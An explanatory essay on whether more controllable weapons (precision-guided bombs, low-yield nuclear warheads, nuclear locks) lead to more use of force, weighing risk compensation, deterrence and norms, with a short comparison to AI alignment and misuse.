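# Whether more controllable weapons are used more: precision weapons, small nuclear weapons, nuclear locks and the comparison with AI

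## What control over a weapon means, and how it can change decisions to use it

A weapon is controllable to the extent that it does what its user intends and nothing else, and works only for authorised users. Since the Second World War, engineers have made weapons more controllable by building bombs that steer towards a target, nuclear warheads that release a small fraction of the energy of older ones, and locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. But people may be more willing to use a weapon they can control, and the extra use could cancel some or all of the benefit of better control.

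Law professor David Koplow's *Death by Moderation* (2010) is about this worry. According to Gatchel's review, the book's central concern is whether less powerful, more accurate weapons weaken "self-deterrence", the restraint that comes from the damage one's own weapons would do. The question has come up again recently. *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder* (Donlevy, 2026) describes the United States as apparently returning to tactical nuclear weapons, most of which it gave up in the 1990s. In Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2026), senators warn that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable".

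### Three kinds of control

In the most familiar kind of control, the weapon is reliable and precise, so it does what its user wanted. Reliability is the probability that it works as designed, and precision is how close it lands to its aim point. The standard example is the precision-guided munition (PGM), a bomb or missile that corrects its course towards the aim point. Gravity, wind and the moment of release determine where an unguided bomb lands. A PGM can compensate for aiming errors and weather in flight, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

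*The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (Correll, 2010) describes how the early laser-guided bomb worked. Texas Instruments designed a kit that ground crews could bolt onto an ordinary bomb. One aircraft held a laser beam on the target, which reflected the light in a cone. A second aircraft dropped the bomb into that cone. A seeker in the bomb's nose picked up the reflection, and the fins flicked between two positions to re-centre it in the seeker's view. The bomb zigzagged down for about 30 seconds, and the first aircraft had to keep its beam on the target the whole time.

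Engineers measure precision by the circular error probable (CEP), which in the U.S. Department of Defense's definition is the radius of a circle within which half of the projectiles should fall. Correll gives a CEP of 1,200 feet for American bombers in 1943, 420 feet at the start of the Vietnam War, and 20 feet for the 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb in its combat tests of 1968. The effect on a single bomb's chances is larger than these figures suggest. If misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance *r* is

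$$1 - 2^{-(r/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

The officer behind the laser-guided bomb wanted a weapon that would routinely hit within 30 feet of its target. With a CEP of 420 feet, one bomb has about a 0.35% chance of landing that close, and it takes 196 bombs to have an even chance of at least one such hit. With a CEP of 20 feet, one bomb has a 79% chance. This fits reasonably well with an Air Force study, cited by Correll, which rated laser-guided bombs 100 to 200 times as effective as unguided ones against very hard targets. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer* gives a figure of 100 times. Before 1972, American aircraft flew 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, and 11 aircraft were lost. The bridge stood until 26 laser-guided bombs, dropped in a single day, knocked one of its spans off the abutment. By 2020, guided munitions had an error of under 3 metres,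 according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Precision Guided Munitions* (2020).

A CEP describes only the closest half of the shots, and the other half land further out. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a blog at Utrecht University, makes this point against talk of surgical strikes. Precision also differs from targeting accuracy, which is whether the aim point is the intended target. Acton, in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, illustrates the difference with the bombing of Belgrade in 1999. American planners had the correct street address of a Yugoslav military procurement office, but human error and out-of-date maps and databases led them to the wrong building. The weapons hit their aim points and destroyed the Chinese embassy, so better guidance would not have helped.

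Another kind of control is limiting a weapon's effects, so that it does little besides what its user wanted. For nuclear weapons the main measure is yield, the energy of the explosion, expressed in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. A current low-yield example is the W76-2, a warhead for American submarine-launched missiles. It is a version of the W76-1, whose yield the Congressional Research Service's *A Low-Yield, Submarine-Launched Nuclear Warhead* (2021) puts at around 100 kilotons. For the W76-2, the Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead* estimates about 5 kilotons, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* lists 8.

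"Low-yield" has no fixed limit, and these warheads are low-yield only compared with other nuclear weapons. A 5-kiloton warhead releases as much energy as 5,000 tons of TNT, while the laser-guided bomb of 1968 weighed one ton, including its casing. Damage also shrinks more slowly than yield, because the radius of a given level of blast grows roughly with the cube root of the energy. A 5-kiloton warhead has an eighteenth of the yield of a 90-kiloton warhead but devastates about a seventh of the area.

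Precision and limited effects often come together, because a bomb that lands closer to its target needs less explosive to destroy it. But a weapon can be precise without having limited effects. The Hellfire, a guided missile that American drones carry, is very precise, yet Intimacies of Remote Warfare quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's description of it as killing everyone within 15 metres and wounding everyone within 20.

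Use control concerns who can fire the weapon. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines it as the systems and procedures that allow timely authorised use of a nuclear explosive while preventing or delaying unauthorised detonation. The best-known use-control device is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, writes that modern PALs are built into the warhead's design and allow only a few attempts at the code. They are hard to bypass, but it can be done, so a PAL delays use by a thief or a rogue crew without ruling it out permanently.

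A PAL separates possession of a weapon from the ability to fire it, without changing where the weapon lands or how large the explosion is. Narang distinguishes ability from authority, since the crew of a British missile submarine has everything it needs on board to launch, whether or not anyone has told it to. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, gives the aim as an "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always detonate when the president orders it and never otherwise. These two requirements can conflict, which is known as the always/never dilemma. A lock makes the weapon useless to its rightful owner if the code fails to arrive in the chaos of a war, but without a lock the weapon works for whoever holds it. The same chapter treats protection against accidents separately, with a design limit of one premature detonation in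 a billion weapon lifetimes under normal conditions.

### Four senses of "use"

The claim that controllable weapons "get used more" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

More use can mean that governments start using force where they would otherwise have held back. The threshold for use is how serious a situation must be before a decision-maker uses a weapon. Acton, for example, writes that guided weapons lowered the political threshold for force.

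More use can mean that commanders who are already fighting choose this weapon over another, or aim it at targets they used to avoid. By Correll's figures, guided weapons made up less than 1% of the munitions that American forces dropped in Vietnam and 68% in Iraq in 2003. That increase doesn't by itself show that there were more wars. Correll also describes how guided weapons widened the range of targets within a war. In 1972 American aircraft could bomb the port of Haiphong without endangering foreign ships in the harbour, and a power plant without damaging the dam beside it.

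With nuclear weapons, "use" often means deploying more of them in more places or keeping them closer to firing. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the submarine USS Tennessee sailed with the W76-2 warhead on one or two of its 20 missiles. Nobody has fired a W76-2 in war, but the navy uses it every day in this sense. Readiness can also change quickly. Narang thinks Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime and would give field units the ability to fire them early in a war with India.

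Finally, a weapon can become more likely to work when someone gives a valid order to fire it, which is the "always" half of the dilemma. If 95 missiles in 100 work instead of 80, more warheads explode per order, even though no one is more willing to give the order.

### A rule for a single decision

A simple rule shows where control enters. Using a weapon is attractive when

$$p \times V > C$$

where *V* is the value of success to the decision-maker, *p* the probability of success, and *C* the expected cost: the attacker's own losses, unintended deaths, and the chance that the other side escalates.

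In an example with invented numbers, success is worth 10. An unguided strike has a 40% chance of success and expected losses of 6, so it nets 4 − 6 = −2, and a leader who follows the rule does not strike. A guided strike has a 90% chance of success and expected losses of 2, so it nets 9 − 2 = +7. Of the 9-point difference, 5 points come from the better odds and 4 from the lower losses.

Under this rule, the threshold for use is *V* = *C*/*p*, which is 15 for the unguided weapon and about 2.2 for the guided one. The new weapon's effect depends on the stakes, as these figures (also invented) show.

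| Value of success | Unguided strike nets | Guided strike nets | Effect of having the guided weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.2 | −0.2 | None: no strike either way |
| 10 | −2 | +7 | A strike that would not have happened |
| 20 | +2 | +16 | The same strike with a different weapon |

The middle row is the only one where control leads to force that would not otherwise have been used. In the bottom row, control probably saves lives. We would need evidence from real crises to know how often they fall in the middle row, because the answer can't be derived from the rule.

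A more controllable weapon can lower some parts of *C* while raising others or leaving them unchanged. Acton argues that guided weapons reduce bystander deaths, reduce the attacker's casualties because aircraft can release them from a distance, and slow the loss of public support in a long campaign. But he also observes that they have led people to hold advanced states to a much stricter standard. Each mistake may therefore harm a government more than it once did, which would raise *C*. For a nuclear weapon, the fear of escalation may be much larger than the other parts. If escalation accounts for 50 points of *C* and bystander deaths for 5, a smaller warhead that removes most of the 5 hardly changes the total, unless leaders also believe that a smaller explosion will provoke a smaller reply.

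A PAL barely touches the decision to fire. It bears on the decision to deploy, where the same reasoning applies with different terms. Suppose that stationing a weapon with an ally is worth 3, and that unauthorised use would cost 5,000. At a chance of one in a thousand the expected cost is 5 and the weapon stays in storage. A lock that cuts the chance to one in ten thousand brings the cost down to 0.5, and deployment now nets +2.5. (These numbers are invented too, and whether anything like this happened with real PALs is a question for the historical record.)

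The rule is crude because leaders seldom have such numbers and because it compares a strike only with doing nothing, even though a blockade or a ground raid may also be available.

### From one decision to total harm

Whether more use is worse depends on how much harm each use does. The total splits into three factors:

**total harm = occasions × chance of use on each occasion × harm per use**

An occasion is a situation in which using the weapon is a real option. The equation is true by definition, because it is occasions × (uses ÷ occasions) × (harm ÷ uses), so it can't be used to make predictions. It is helpful because it separates three quantities that better control can change in different directions.

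Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government has 100 occasions to strike, does so on 10 of them, and causes 50 units of harm each time, for a total of 500. Guided weapons cut the harm per strike to 10 units and raise the chance of a strike from 10% to 40%. The government now strikes 40 times and causes 400 units of harm. The public is better off, although the critics were right that force became more common. Now suppose precision also allows strikes on city targets that were previously off limits, which raises the number of occasions to 150. The government then strikes 60 times and causes 600 units of harm. Harm per strike fell fivefold, so total harm exceeds its original level only if the number of strikes rises more than fivefold, and here it rose sixfold.

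Harm per use is the hardest of the three to measure, partly because some of it comes late. Intimacies of Remote Warfare cites an estimate that as many as 100,000 people died indirectly after the destruction of water and electricity plants in the 1991 Gulf War. A count of people killed by the blasts would miss all of these deaths. Harm per use is even harder to measure for a low-yield nuclear weapon, because it is an average over two very different outcomes, one in which the war stops after a single small explosion and one in which it goes on to large ones. The identity also leaves out any good that the use of force does, so it can't show whether a given war was justified.

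### Why people ask this about AI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use a narrow technical sense of aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not what they want is good. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. In the decision rule, alignment raises *p* for anyone with access, including someone who hopes to seize power or kill large numbers of people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people can't carry out such plans with a very capable system that fails to follow their goals, so deliberate misuse on a catastrophic scale seems to need AI that is at least fairly well aligned. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likewise supposes that AI does what humans want before he describes how terrorists or governments might exploit it. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum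 and Dung are right, solving alignment would reduce the danger of AI that pursues its own aims but could raise the risk of misuse, though they think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid this trade-off.

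## Three views of how control affects use

The fear that aligned AI would serve people who mean harm resembles an older one about weapons. Some writers believe better control makes leaders more willing to use force. Others believe it deters attacks, or at least makes the ones that happen less deadly. Still others think control matters little compared with what states want, how much power they have and what they regard as acceptable.

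### Control raises the chance of use

In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led air attacks crippled Iraq's army before the ground assault began. In *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power*, the political scientist Eliot Cohen (1994) tried to explain why bombing had become so attractive to politicians. He wrote that air power appears to offer "gratification without commitment". A government that lands an army has to supply it, defend it and eventually get it out, but aircraft can attack one day and stay on the ground the next, so leaders may think they can fight a little at a time. Cohen saw this appeal even among people who had hated the bombing of Iraq. The columnist Anthony Lewis wrote during the war that nobody should again tolerate talk of "surgical strikes", but later recommended precision air attacks in Bosnia as a course of minimum risk.

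Cohen thought the appeal rested on an illusion, and called "the fantasy of near-bloodless uses of force" perhaps the war's most dangerous legacy. A laser-guided bomb may hit a hospital if its steering fails or a cloud hides the target. Better guidance also can't change the fact that force works by killing people and making others afraid of dying.

So his worry is partly about what leaders believe. In the decision rule *p* × *V* > *C*, a leader acts on estimates of *p* and *C* that can be wrong. Suppose a leader believes the guided strike from the earlier example has a 90% chance of success and expected losses of 2, and the goal is worth only 3. The strike seems to net 2.7 − 2 = +0.7. If the true chance is 70% and the true losses are 4, it nets 2.1 − 4 = −1.9. Leaders could therefore use force unwisely more often with a weapon they think is more controllable than it is than with one they understand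 well.

Cohen returned to the subject that April in *The Peril of Force in Penny Packets* (1994), published in the Los Angeles Times. In a recent attack on the Bosnian Serbs, aircraft tried to drop four bombs. One never left its aircraft, two were duds, and the last may or may not have hit its target. The Serbs reacted with contempt and took United Nations hostages. Cohen advised dropping many bombs over a short time if the cause justified force at all. He objected to the small, tentative strikes that a sense of control invites.

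Acton thinks guided weapons lowered the political threshold for using force and that cyber weapons could lower it further, because cyber weapons put the attacker's own people in almost no danger, seldom kill bystanders, and let a government deny involvement more plausibly. *Casual War* (2000), an article about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, applies similar reasoning to voters. It argues that precision weapons let the alliance fight from the air alone and so avoid the political risk at home of sending ground troops.

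The legal scholar Paul Kahn gave a moral and a political version of the argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). The moral version starts from the usual view that soldiers may kill one another because each endangers the other. If one army can kill without danger to itself, that reason no longer applies. Kahn concludes, in Simpson's (2015) summary, that the stronger side's soldiers have to treat their opponents more as police would. Police officers may not shoot people simply for belonging to the other side. This rule would restrict killing if armies took it seriously.

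Kahn's political version bears more directly on how often governments fight. A president who wants to send citizens to die needs the public's consent, or at least its tolerance. People are much more willing to let a president decide alone to use force when none of their own will be hurt. On this account, a weapon that removes the risk to soldiers also removes the need for a public argument before a war.

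In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn examines the American effort since Vietnam to fight with less cruelty. He is as concerned with how wars continue as with how they start. The ethics of war has long distinguished between the reasons for fighting and the means. *The Moral and Ethical Implications of Precision-Guided Munitions* (Murray, 2007) quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer on this: "war is always judged twice". Moyn complains that Americans became so absorbed in judging the means that they stopped judging the reasons.

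Moyn's clearest illustration, in The Nation's *The Problem With Making War “Humane”*, compares two scandals. In 1969 Americans learned that their soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, and the news strengthened an already large antiwar movement. In 2004 they learned that soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The government dealt with the abuse and the war went on. People had less reason to end a war once it was fought with fewer atrocities. Moyn credits the novelist Leo Tolstoy with seeing this danger in the nineteenth century, when reformers first proposed to reduce suffering in war through law.

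In The Guardian's *How the U.S. Created a World of Endless War* (2021), Moyn argues that President Barack Obama expanded the war on terror while making it sustainable for the public at home. Keenan (2022), in *The fight for humane war*, reads the book as claiming that less brutality makes a war politically easier to start and much easier to prolong. Moyn is more careful in interviews. He told Ferenc Laczo (2021), in *Samuel Moyn on the US’ Attempt to Humanise its Imperial Burden*, that humane war is a noble cause and entrenches war only sometimes. He also gives lawyers and activists much of the responsibility, so guided weapons are only one part of his argument about humane warfare.

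Murray, an American air force officer, considered the extreme case of perfect aerial precision, which he defined as the ability to hit a target with certainty, using no more force than necessary and doing no unintended damage. He argued that it would raise dilemmas about whether to fight as well as how. If the aircrew are also safe, almost nothing is left to trouble the public at home. The remaining harms are the enemy's response and the deaths of the people the attacker meant to kill.

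### Risk compensation, and the reverse case

Economists call this pattern risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risk smaller. The classic study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the 1960s the American government required car makers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. In Peltzman's model, drivers weigh the benefits of fast, aggressive driving against the danger of a crash, so they drive faster and more aggressively when a seat belt reduces that danger.

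He used the pattern of deaths before regulation to predict how many would have occurred without it, and found that the rules had not reduced total deaths. Over time, deaths among car occupants seemed to fall and those among pedestrians to rise, and there were more non-fatal crashes. A comparison between states did not show this shift from occupants to pedestrians.

Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's statistics, and his claim of a complete offset has not held up well. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tracked belt use and deaths across American states. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, although by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. Risk compensation remains plausible, but its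 size can't be assumed.

A safeguard with a small effect is much easier to cancel than one with a large effect. If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, drivers need to take only 20% more risk to wipe out the benefit. Cancelling the fivefold cut in harm per strike in the earlier example would take five times as many strikes.

Cars also differ from weapons in who bears the danger. Reckless drivers may kill themselves, whereas a leader who orders an air strike on another continent risks very little. A seat belt protects the driver but not pedestrians, much as firing a missile from a safe distance protects the pilot. Better guidance protects bystanders, as a soft bumper protects pedestrians. A guided missile can protect both the pilot and bystanders, so we could infer little about the net effect of guided weapons even from a settled result about seat belts.

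If control encourages use, lack of control should discourage it. The standard example is President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. He gave up all methods of biological warfare, limited research to defence and asked for plans to dispose of the existing weapons. In the same statement he kept chemical weapons, whose gas may drift but doesn't spread from person to person, and promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first.

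The contrast fits the theory well, though Nixon had other reasons for giving up biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap weapon of mass killing would have helped poorer states more. The Soviet Union had just as much to fear from epidemics, yet it ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Uncontrollable effects can support a decision to give up a weapon, but they don't seem to be enough on their own.

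### Control prevents attacks or makes them less deadly

Defenders of controllable weapons often begin with the adversary's decision whether to attack. If a government can answer an attack on an ally only by destroying the attacker's cities, and the attacker can destroy its cities in return, the attacker may reasonably doubt that the government would retaliate. General Maxwell Taylor complained in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960) that the American policy of massive retaliation left leaders to choose between general nuclear war and retreat. In 1970, Nixon asked Congress whether a president should have no option except the mass killing of enemy civilians, knowing that the mass killing of Americans would follow.

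A more limited weapon gives a leader a threat that an opponent can believe. The opponent is then less likely to test that threat, so the leader's willingness to use the weapon keeps it unused. American officials have made this argument for low-yield nuclear warheads.

The reasoning becomes clearer with a rule for the challenger. Let *q* be the chance that the defender carries out its threat, *G* the challenger's gain if the defender does nothing, and *L* the challenger's loss if the defender acts. A challenge is attractive when

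$$(1-q) \times G > q \times L$$

In an example with invented numbers, a challenger gains 10 if the defender does not act. The defender threatens 1,000 units of damage but has only a 0.5% chance of acting, so the challenger expects to net 9.95 − 5 = +4.95 and goes ahead. If the defender then acquires a limited weapon that would do 50 units of damage, and its chance of acting rises to 50%, the challenger expects to net 5 − 25 = −20 and is deterred. The threatened damage is twenty times smaller, but it deters better because the challenger believes the defender might inflict it.

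Some challengers will misjudge the defender or feel that they have no choice, and in those cases the limited weapon is a hundred times more likely to be used. On average, 100 challenges lead to half a use and 500 units of harm with the large threat, compared with 50 uses and 2,500 units of harm with the limited one. Total harm falls only if better deterrence brings the number of challenges below 20, and the expected number of uses falls only if it brings them below one. Limited options could therefore reduce harm even if their supporters are wrong that they make use less likely. These figures assume that a small attack stays small, which many critics of limited nuclear options doubt.

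For conventional weapons, the defence rests more on reducing the harm done by each use. The American military lawyer Charles Dunlap (1999), in *Technology*, quotes George and Meredith Friedman's book *The Future of War* as typical of the hopes that guided weapons raised. The Friedmans compared a cruise missile striking its exact target with the city bombing of the Second World War. They thought war might be permanent but need not bring slaughter on the scale of the twentieth century. If the war is going to happen anyway, a guided bomb should be compared with the unguided raid it replaces. Precision also puts fewer of the attacker's aircrew at risk, because fewer have to fly against each target.

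The philosopher Bradley Strawser went further in *Moral Predators* (2010) and argued that armed forces have a duty to use drones. He reasoned that anyone who orders another person to do something worthwhile should not expose that person to lethal danger unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. Just as nobody should send a technician to defuse a bomb by hand if a robot can do it equally well, a commander shouldn't send a pilot if a drone can do the job equally well.

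Strawser attached two conditions: the mission must be justified, and the drone must distinguish fighters from civilians at least as well as the alternative. He rejected the complaint that drones make war too easy. His principle suggests a reason, which is that body armour also makes fighting less dangerous for soldiers, and few people would forbid it on those grounds. Kahn could answer that armour only reduces a soldier's risk, whereas a drone takes the soldier off the battlefield. They would then disagree about whether removing the remaining risk changes how a country decides whether to fight.

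A defender of precision weapons can also accept that force will become more common. Suppose a government does nothing about a massacre because it could stop the killing only by bombing that would kill thousands of bystanders. With a precise weapon, the government may act, and people who support such interventions would consider this a benefit.

Dunlap doubted that precision weapons would still save lives once enemies adapted to them. He opened his essay with the poet John Donne, who believed in 1621 that artillery had made wars shorter and less bloody. In 1991 American guided bombs destroyed a command bunker in Baghdad. The planners did not know that the families of Iraqi officials were sheltering there. After the pictures appeared, American leaders stopped nearly all bombing of the city. An adversary could conclude that civilians are a good defence against guided weapons. Dunlap also cited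 forces that scatter into towns, and Iraq's burning of Kuwaiti oil wells, whose smoke made guided weapons less effective. His most alarming example was a Russian general who wanted the right to treat an enemy's first use of precision weapons as the start of unrestricted nuclear war.

Nuclear locks fit the case for control better than guided bombs do, because they hinder thieves and rogue crews without giving a leader new reasons to fire. The worry about locks is their effect on deployment.

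### Interests, power and norms decide

States have used a great deal of force without precision weapons, which is a challenge to the view that precision drives the use of force. Keenan recounts the firebombing of German and Japanese cities, the Korean War, in which more than 4 million people died, about half of them civilians, and the use of napalm on Vietnamese villages. In the Gulf War, by Cohen's figures, American-led forces dropped about 210,000 unguided bombs and 9,300 guided ones, so only about one bomb in 24 was guided. Japan's air force, meanwhile, owns guided bombs but has never dropped one in a war.

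People who stress interests think few crises fall in the middle range of *V*, where the decision rule makes the use of weapons depend on control. They expect a government that believes its survival is at stake to use whatever weapons it has, and one with no serious quarrel to use none.

Power affects use through *C*. During the Cold War, an American intervention could lead to a confrontation with the Soviet Union. That danger largely disappeared in 1991, the same year the Gulf War made guided bombs famous. A later rise in American interventions would fit either explanation, so timing alone can't show which is right.

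The National Interest's *America's Ultimate Weapon of War* (2014) weighs guided weapons against the end of the Cold War as causes of American intervention. Without a Soviet rival, the United States would have found it easier to intervene with any weapons, and the Soviet collapse may also have created more disorder in which to intervene. The essay attributes the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly to American dominance. But it concludes that guided weapons had a significant effect of their own, arguing that NATO probably wouldn't have fought over Kosovo without precise weapons and that few analysts would have predicted so many simultaneous air campaigns from the end of the Cold War alone.

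Moyn partly concedes the opposing view. He told Laczo that American opposition to war declined in the period of unrivalled power after 1989, and that some new imperial ethics was then almost inevitable. History News Network's *Not Humane, Just Invisible* describes the supposed peace of the British Empire's era as one of endless war. If liberal empires fought continually before guided missiles existed, drones may have changed only how they fight. Keenan adds that Moyn says little about other states that fought repeatedly, such as Russia in Chechnya, Georgia and Ukraine.

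Norms are the remaining part of this explanation, and the most developed account of them is the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's work on nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States never attacked the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. It explains less well why the United States didn't use them against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, since neither had any. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Tannenwald argued that after 1945 people widely came to believe that using these weapons first is wrong. By "taboo" she means this belief, not just the fact that nobody has used the weapons since.

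On her account, the taboo gives leaders another reason not to use nuclear weapons, because they expect outrage if they do. Over time it also changes which options officials take seriously, so some proposals never reach the leader. She also argues that the taboo makes people object less to very destructive conventional bombing, because nuclear weapons seem uniquely abhorrent.

The penalty for breaking the nuclear taboo depends mostly on whether a weapon is nuclear and hardly at all on its yield. A leader who fires a 5-kiloton warhead breaks the taboo just as one who fires a 100-kiloton warhead does. In the 1960s the American army had a nuclear weapon called the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only 10 or 20 tons of TNT (0.01 to 0.02 kilotons), and never used it in battle. T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) offers a less demanding explanation, that leaders hold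 back mainly because use would damage their country's reputation. Leaders with that concern might be more willing to set off a very small explosion in a remote place, while a true taboo should be harder to shift.

Control also affects norms, however, so the two are not fully separate causes. Nixon cited the uncontrollable effects of biological weapons as a reason to give them up, and the norm against them later grew stronger. Precision has also made people less tolerant of mistakes, as Acton observed. In The National Interest's example, people could see a stray B-52 bomb hitting a school in Hanoi as a tragic accident of war, but a guided missile that destroys a house full of refugees looks deliberate. With nuclear weapons, control could instead weaken the norm, because the taboo depends on a clear line that very small warheads might blur.

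### Where the views part

The disagreements fall on different factors of total harm, which is occasions × chance of use × harm per use.

People who trust limited nuclear options expect fewer occasions to use weapons, because opponents who believe a threat will not test it. Moyn expects more, since each additional year of war brings more opportunities to strike. Evidence on deterrence is especially hard to get, because a crisis that never happened leaves few records. The dispute over locks is whether they prevent more opportunities for unauthorised use than governments create by putting weapons in more places.

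Whether more controllable weapons are used more depends on what restrains leaders. If the main restraint is the prospect of dead soldiers and bystanders, governments that acquire precise weapons should use force more often in disputes of similar importance. If rivals and interests matter more, the use of force should change after political events such as the Soviet collapse, including in countries whose weapons stayed the same. If the nuclear taboo is strong, lower yields should make little difference to a leader's willingness to use nuclear weapons. The most useful comparisons would be between crises with similar stakes and risks of escalation, in which one government had precise weapons and the other did not.

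Defenders of precision weapons have their strongest claim on harm per use, at least if one counts only the people killed by the explosion. Dunlap objects that the enemy may afterwards hide among civilians, or that the population may be left without electricity and clean water. For nuclear weapons, the question is whether a war that begins with one small explosion would end there. Nobody has experience of this, because the only country attacked with nuclear weapons had none with which to reply.

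## Whether precision-guided weapons led to more uses of force

Governments have fought with guided bombs since the Vietnam War, so there is a long record on which to test these views. Counts of munitions show that commanders who were already at war switched from unguided bombs to guided ones. It is much harder to establish whether guided bombs also led governments to use force more often, because that depends on what leaders would have done without them.

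### How guidance changed a bombing raid

In the Second World War, "precision" bombing meant dropping a string of bombs within a quarter of a mile of the aim point, which took hundreds of bombers. *Political Airpower, Part II*, by two American air force officers (Benitez and Pietrucha, 2016), traces how that changed. In May 1972, 16 aircraft attacked the Paul Doumer bridge in Hanoi with television-guided bombs and missed. The next day, four aircraft dropped eight laser-guided bombs, and all eight hit.

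Results on most days were worse than that. Watts's *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (2013) cites an air force count of nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs dropped between February 1972 and February 1973, of which just under half were direct hits. Even so, aircraft needed far less bomb tonnage than before. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American aircraft in 1972 needed 12.5 tons of bombs to bring down one span of a bridge, 95% less than in the Second World War, which implies about 250 tons then. By 1991 they needed four tons.

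Laser guidance fails when the crew can't see the target. During the 1991 Gulf War, according to Benitez and Pietrucha, crews called off one in three laser-guided attacks because of cloud, sandstorms or smoke. The air force responded with the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. The bomb carries its target's coordinates. Motion sensors estimate its position as it falls, Global Positioning System signals correct the estimate, and fins steer it towards the coordinates. Nobody has to hold a beam on the target, so one aircraft can attack several targets in a single pass and in any weather.

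The kit is also cheap. Watts puts its average cost at about $27,000, compared with $1.4 million for a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that ships and submarines fire from hundreds of miles away. In 1999 only the B-2 stealth bomber could drop JDAMs. By 2001 practically all American combat aircraft could, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*.

A satellite-guided bomb flies to its coordinates even if the target has moved, so mobile targets remained hard to hit. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew about 1,460 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles and their support sites. Acton notes that none was confirmed to have destroyed a mobile launcher.

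### How much of the bombing became guided

Hacker (2023), in *Beyond Precision*, compiled figures for the main American air campaigns after the Cold War. The Libyan row covers all of NATO.

| Campaign | Days | Guided munitions | Share of all munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 43 | 17,161 | 7.6% |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | 78 | 6,728 | 29% |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | 176 | 12,001 | 69% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | 19,948 | 68% |
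| Libya, 2011 | 234 | 7,642 | 100% |
| Islamic State, 2014–2019 | about 1,700 | most of 115,983 | not given |

Hacker's share for 1991 is higher than Cohen's one bomb in 24 because it includes guided missiles. Other counts differ slightly but show the same trend. Watts, for example, puts the guided share in 2003 at "over 60 percent".

American forces fired only about a sixth more guided weapons in the second war against Iraq than in the first. The guided share rose from 8% to 68% because the number of unguided bombs fell from over 210,000 in 1991 to under 10,000 in 2003, by Watts's figures. Commanders were replacing unguided bombs with guided weapons and dropping far fewer bombs overall.

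American forces relied less on guided weapons as the 1999 campaign went on. In April, officials told the Los Angeles Times that nearly 100% of American strikes used them (*Almost All U.S. Airstrikes Involve 'Smart' Bombs*), but the figure for the whole campaign was 29%. Hacker explains that stocks of guided weapons ran low, and the Pentagon's own review found that older bombs became more useful once the weather had improved and Yugoslav air defences had weakened. So a government may enter a war because it has precise weapons and then fight much of it with imprecise ones. Acton observes that even where supplies last, states tend to choose targets for their precise weapons less selectively as a conflict goes on.

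### Whether the same force would have been used anyway

The cruise-missile strikes of the 1990s were small, and most were over within hours. In June 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered 23 Tomahawks fired at Iraq's intelligence headquarters in response to a plot to kill his predecessor. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, he attacked camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan. Benitez and Pietrucha explain that cruise missiles are appealing because they put no pilot at risk, need no foreign air base and leave no cockpit video to account for.

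Without such missiles, Clinton would have had to send aircraft or troops deep into Afghanistan and plan to rescue anyone who was shot down. He would probably have done nothing there that month. It is less clear whether the strike on Baghdad depended on having missiles, since American aircraft were already patrolling over Iraq. President Ronald Reagan had sent crewed aircraft to bomb Libya in 1986, after a bombing in Berlin killed American soldiers. The United States lost one aircraft and its two crew in that raid.

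But some of those aircraft carried laser-guided bombs. In Bateman and Stern (2026), *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars*, a podcast about the history of the laser-guided bomb, the journalist Jeffrey Stern treats the Libyan raid as an early sign of how such weapons would affect decisions to use force. Reagan did not have to move battalions into position, so he could plan the attack in secret with a small group. If Stern is right, precision lowers the threshold for using force partly because leaders can decide without involving people who might object. This is close to Kahn's point about public consent, but it applies to officials and allies as well as voters.

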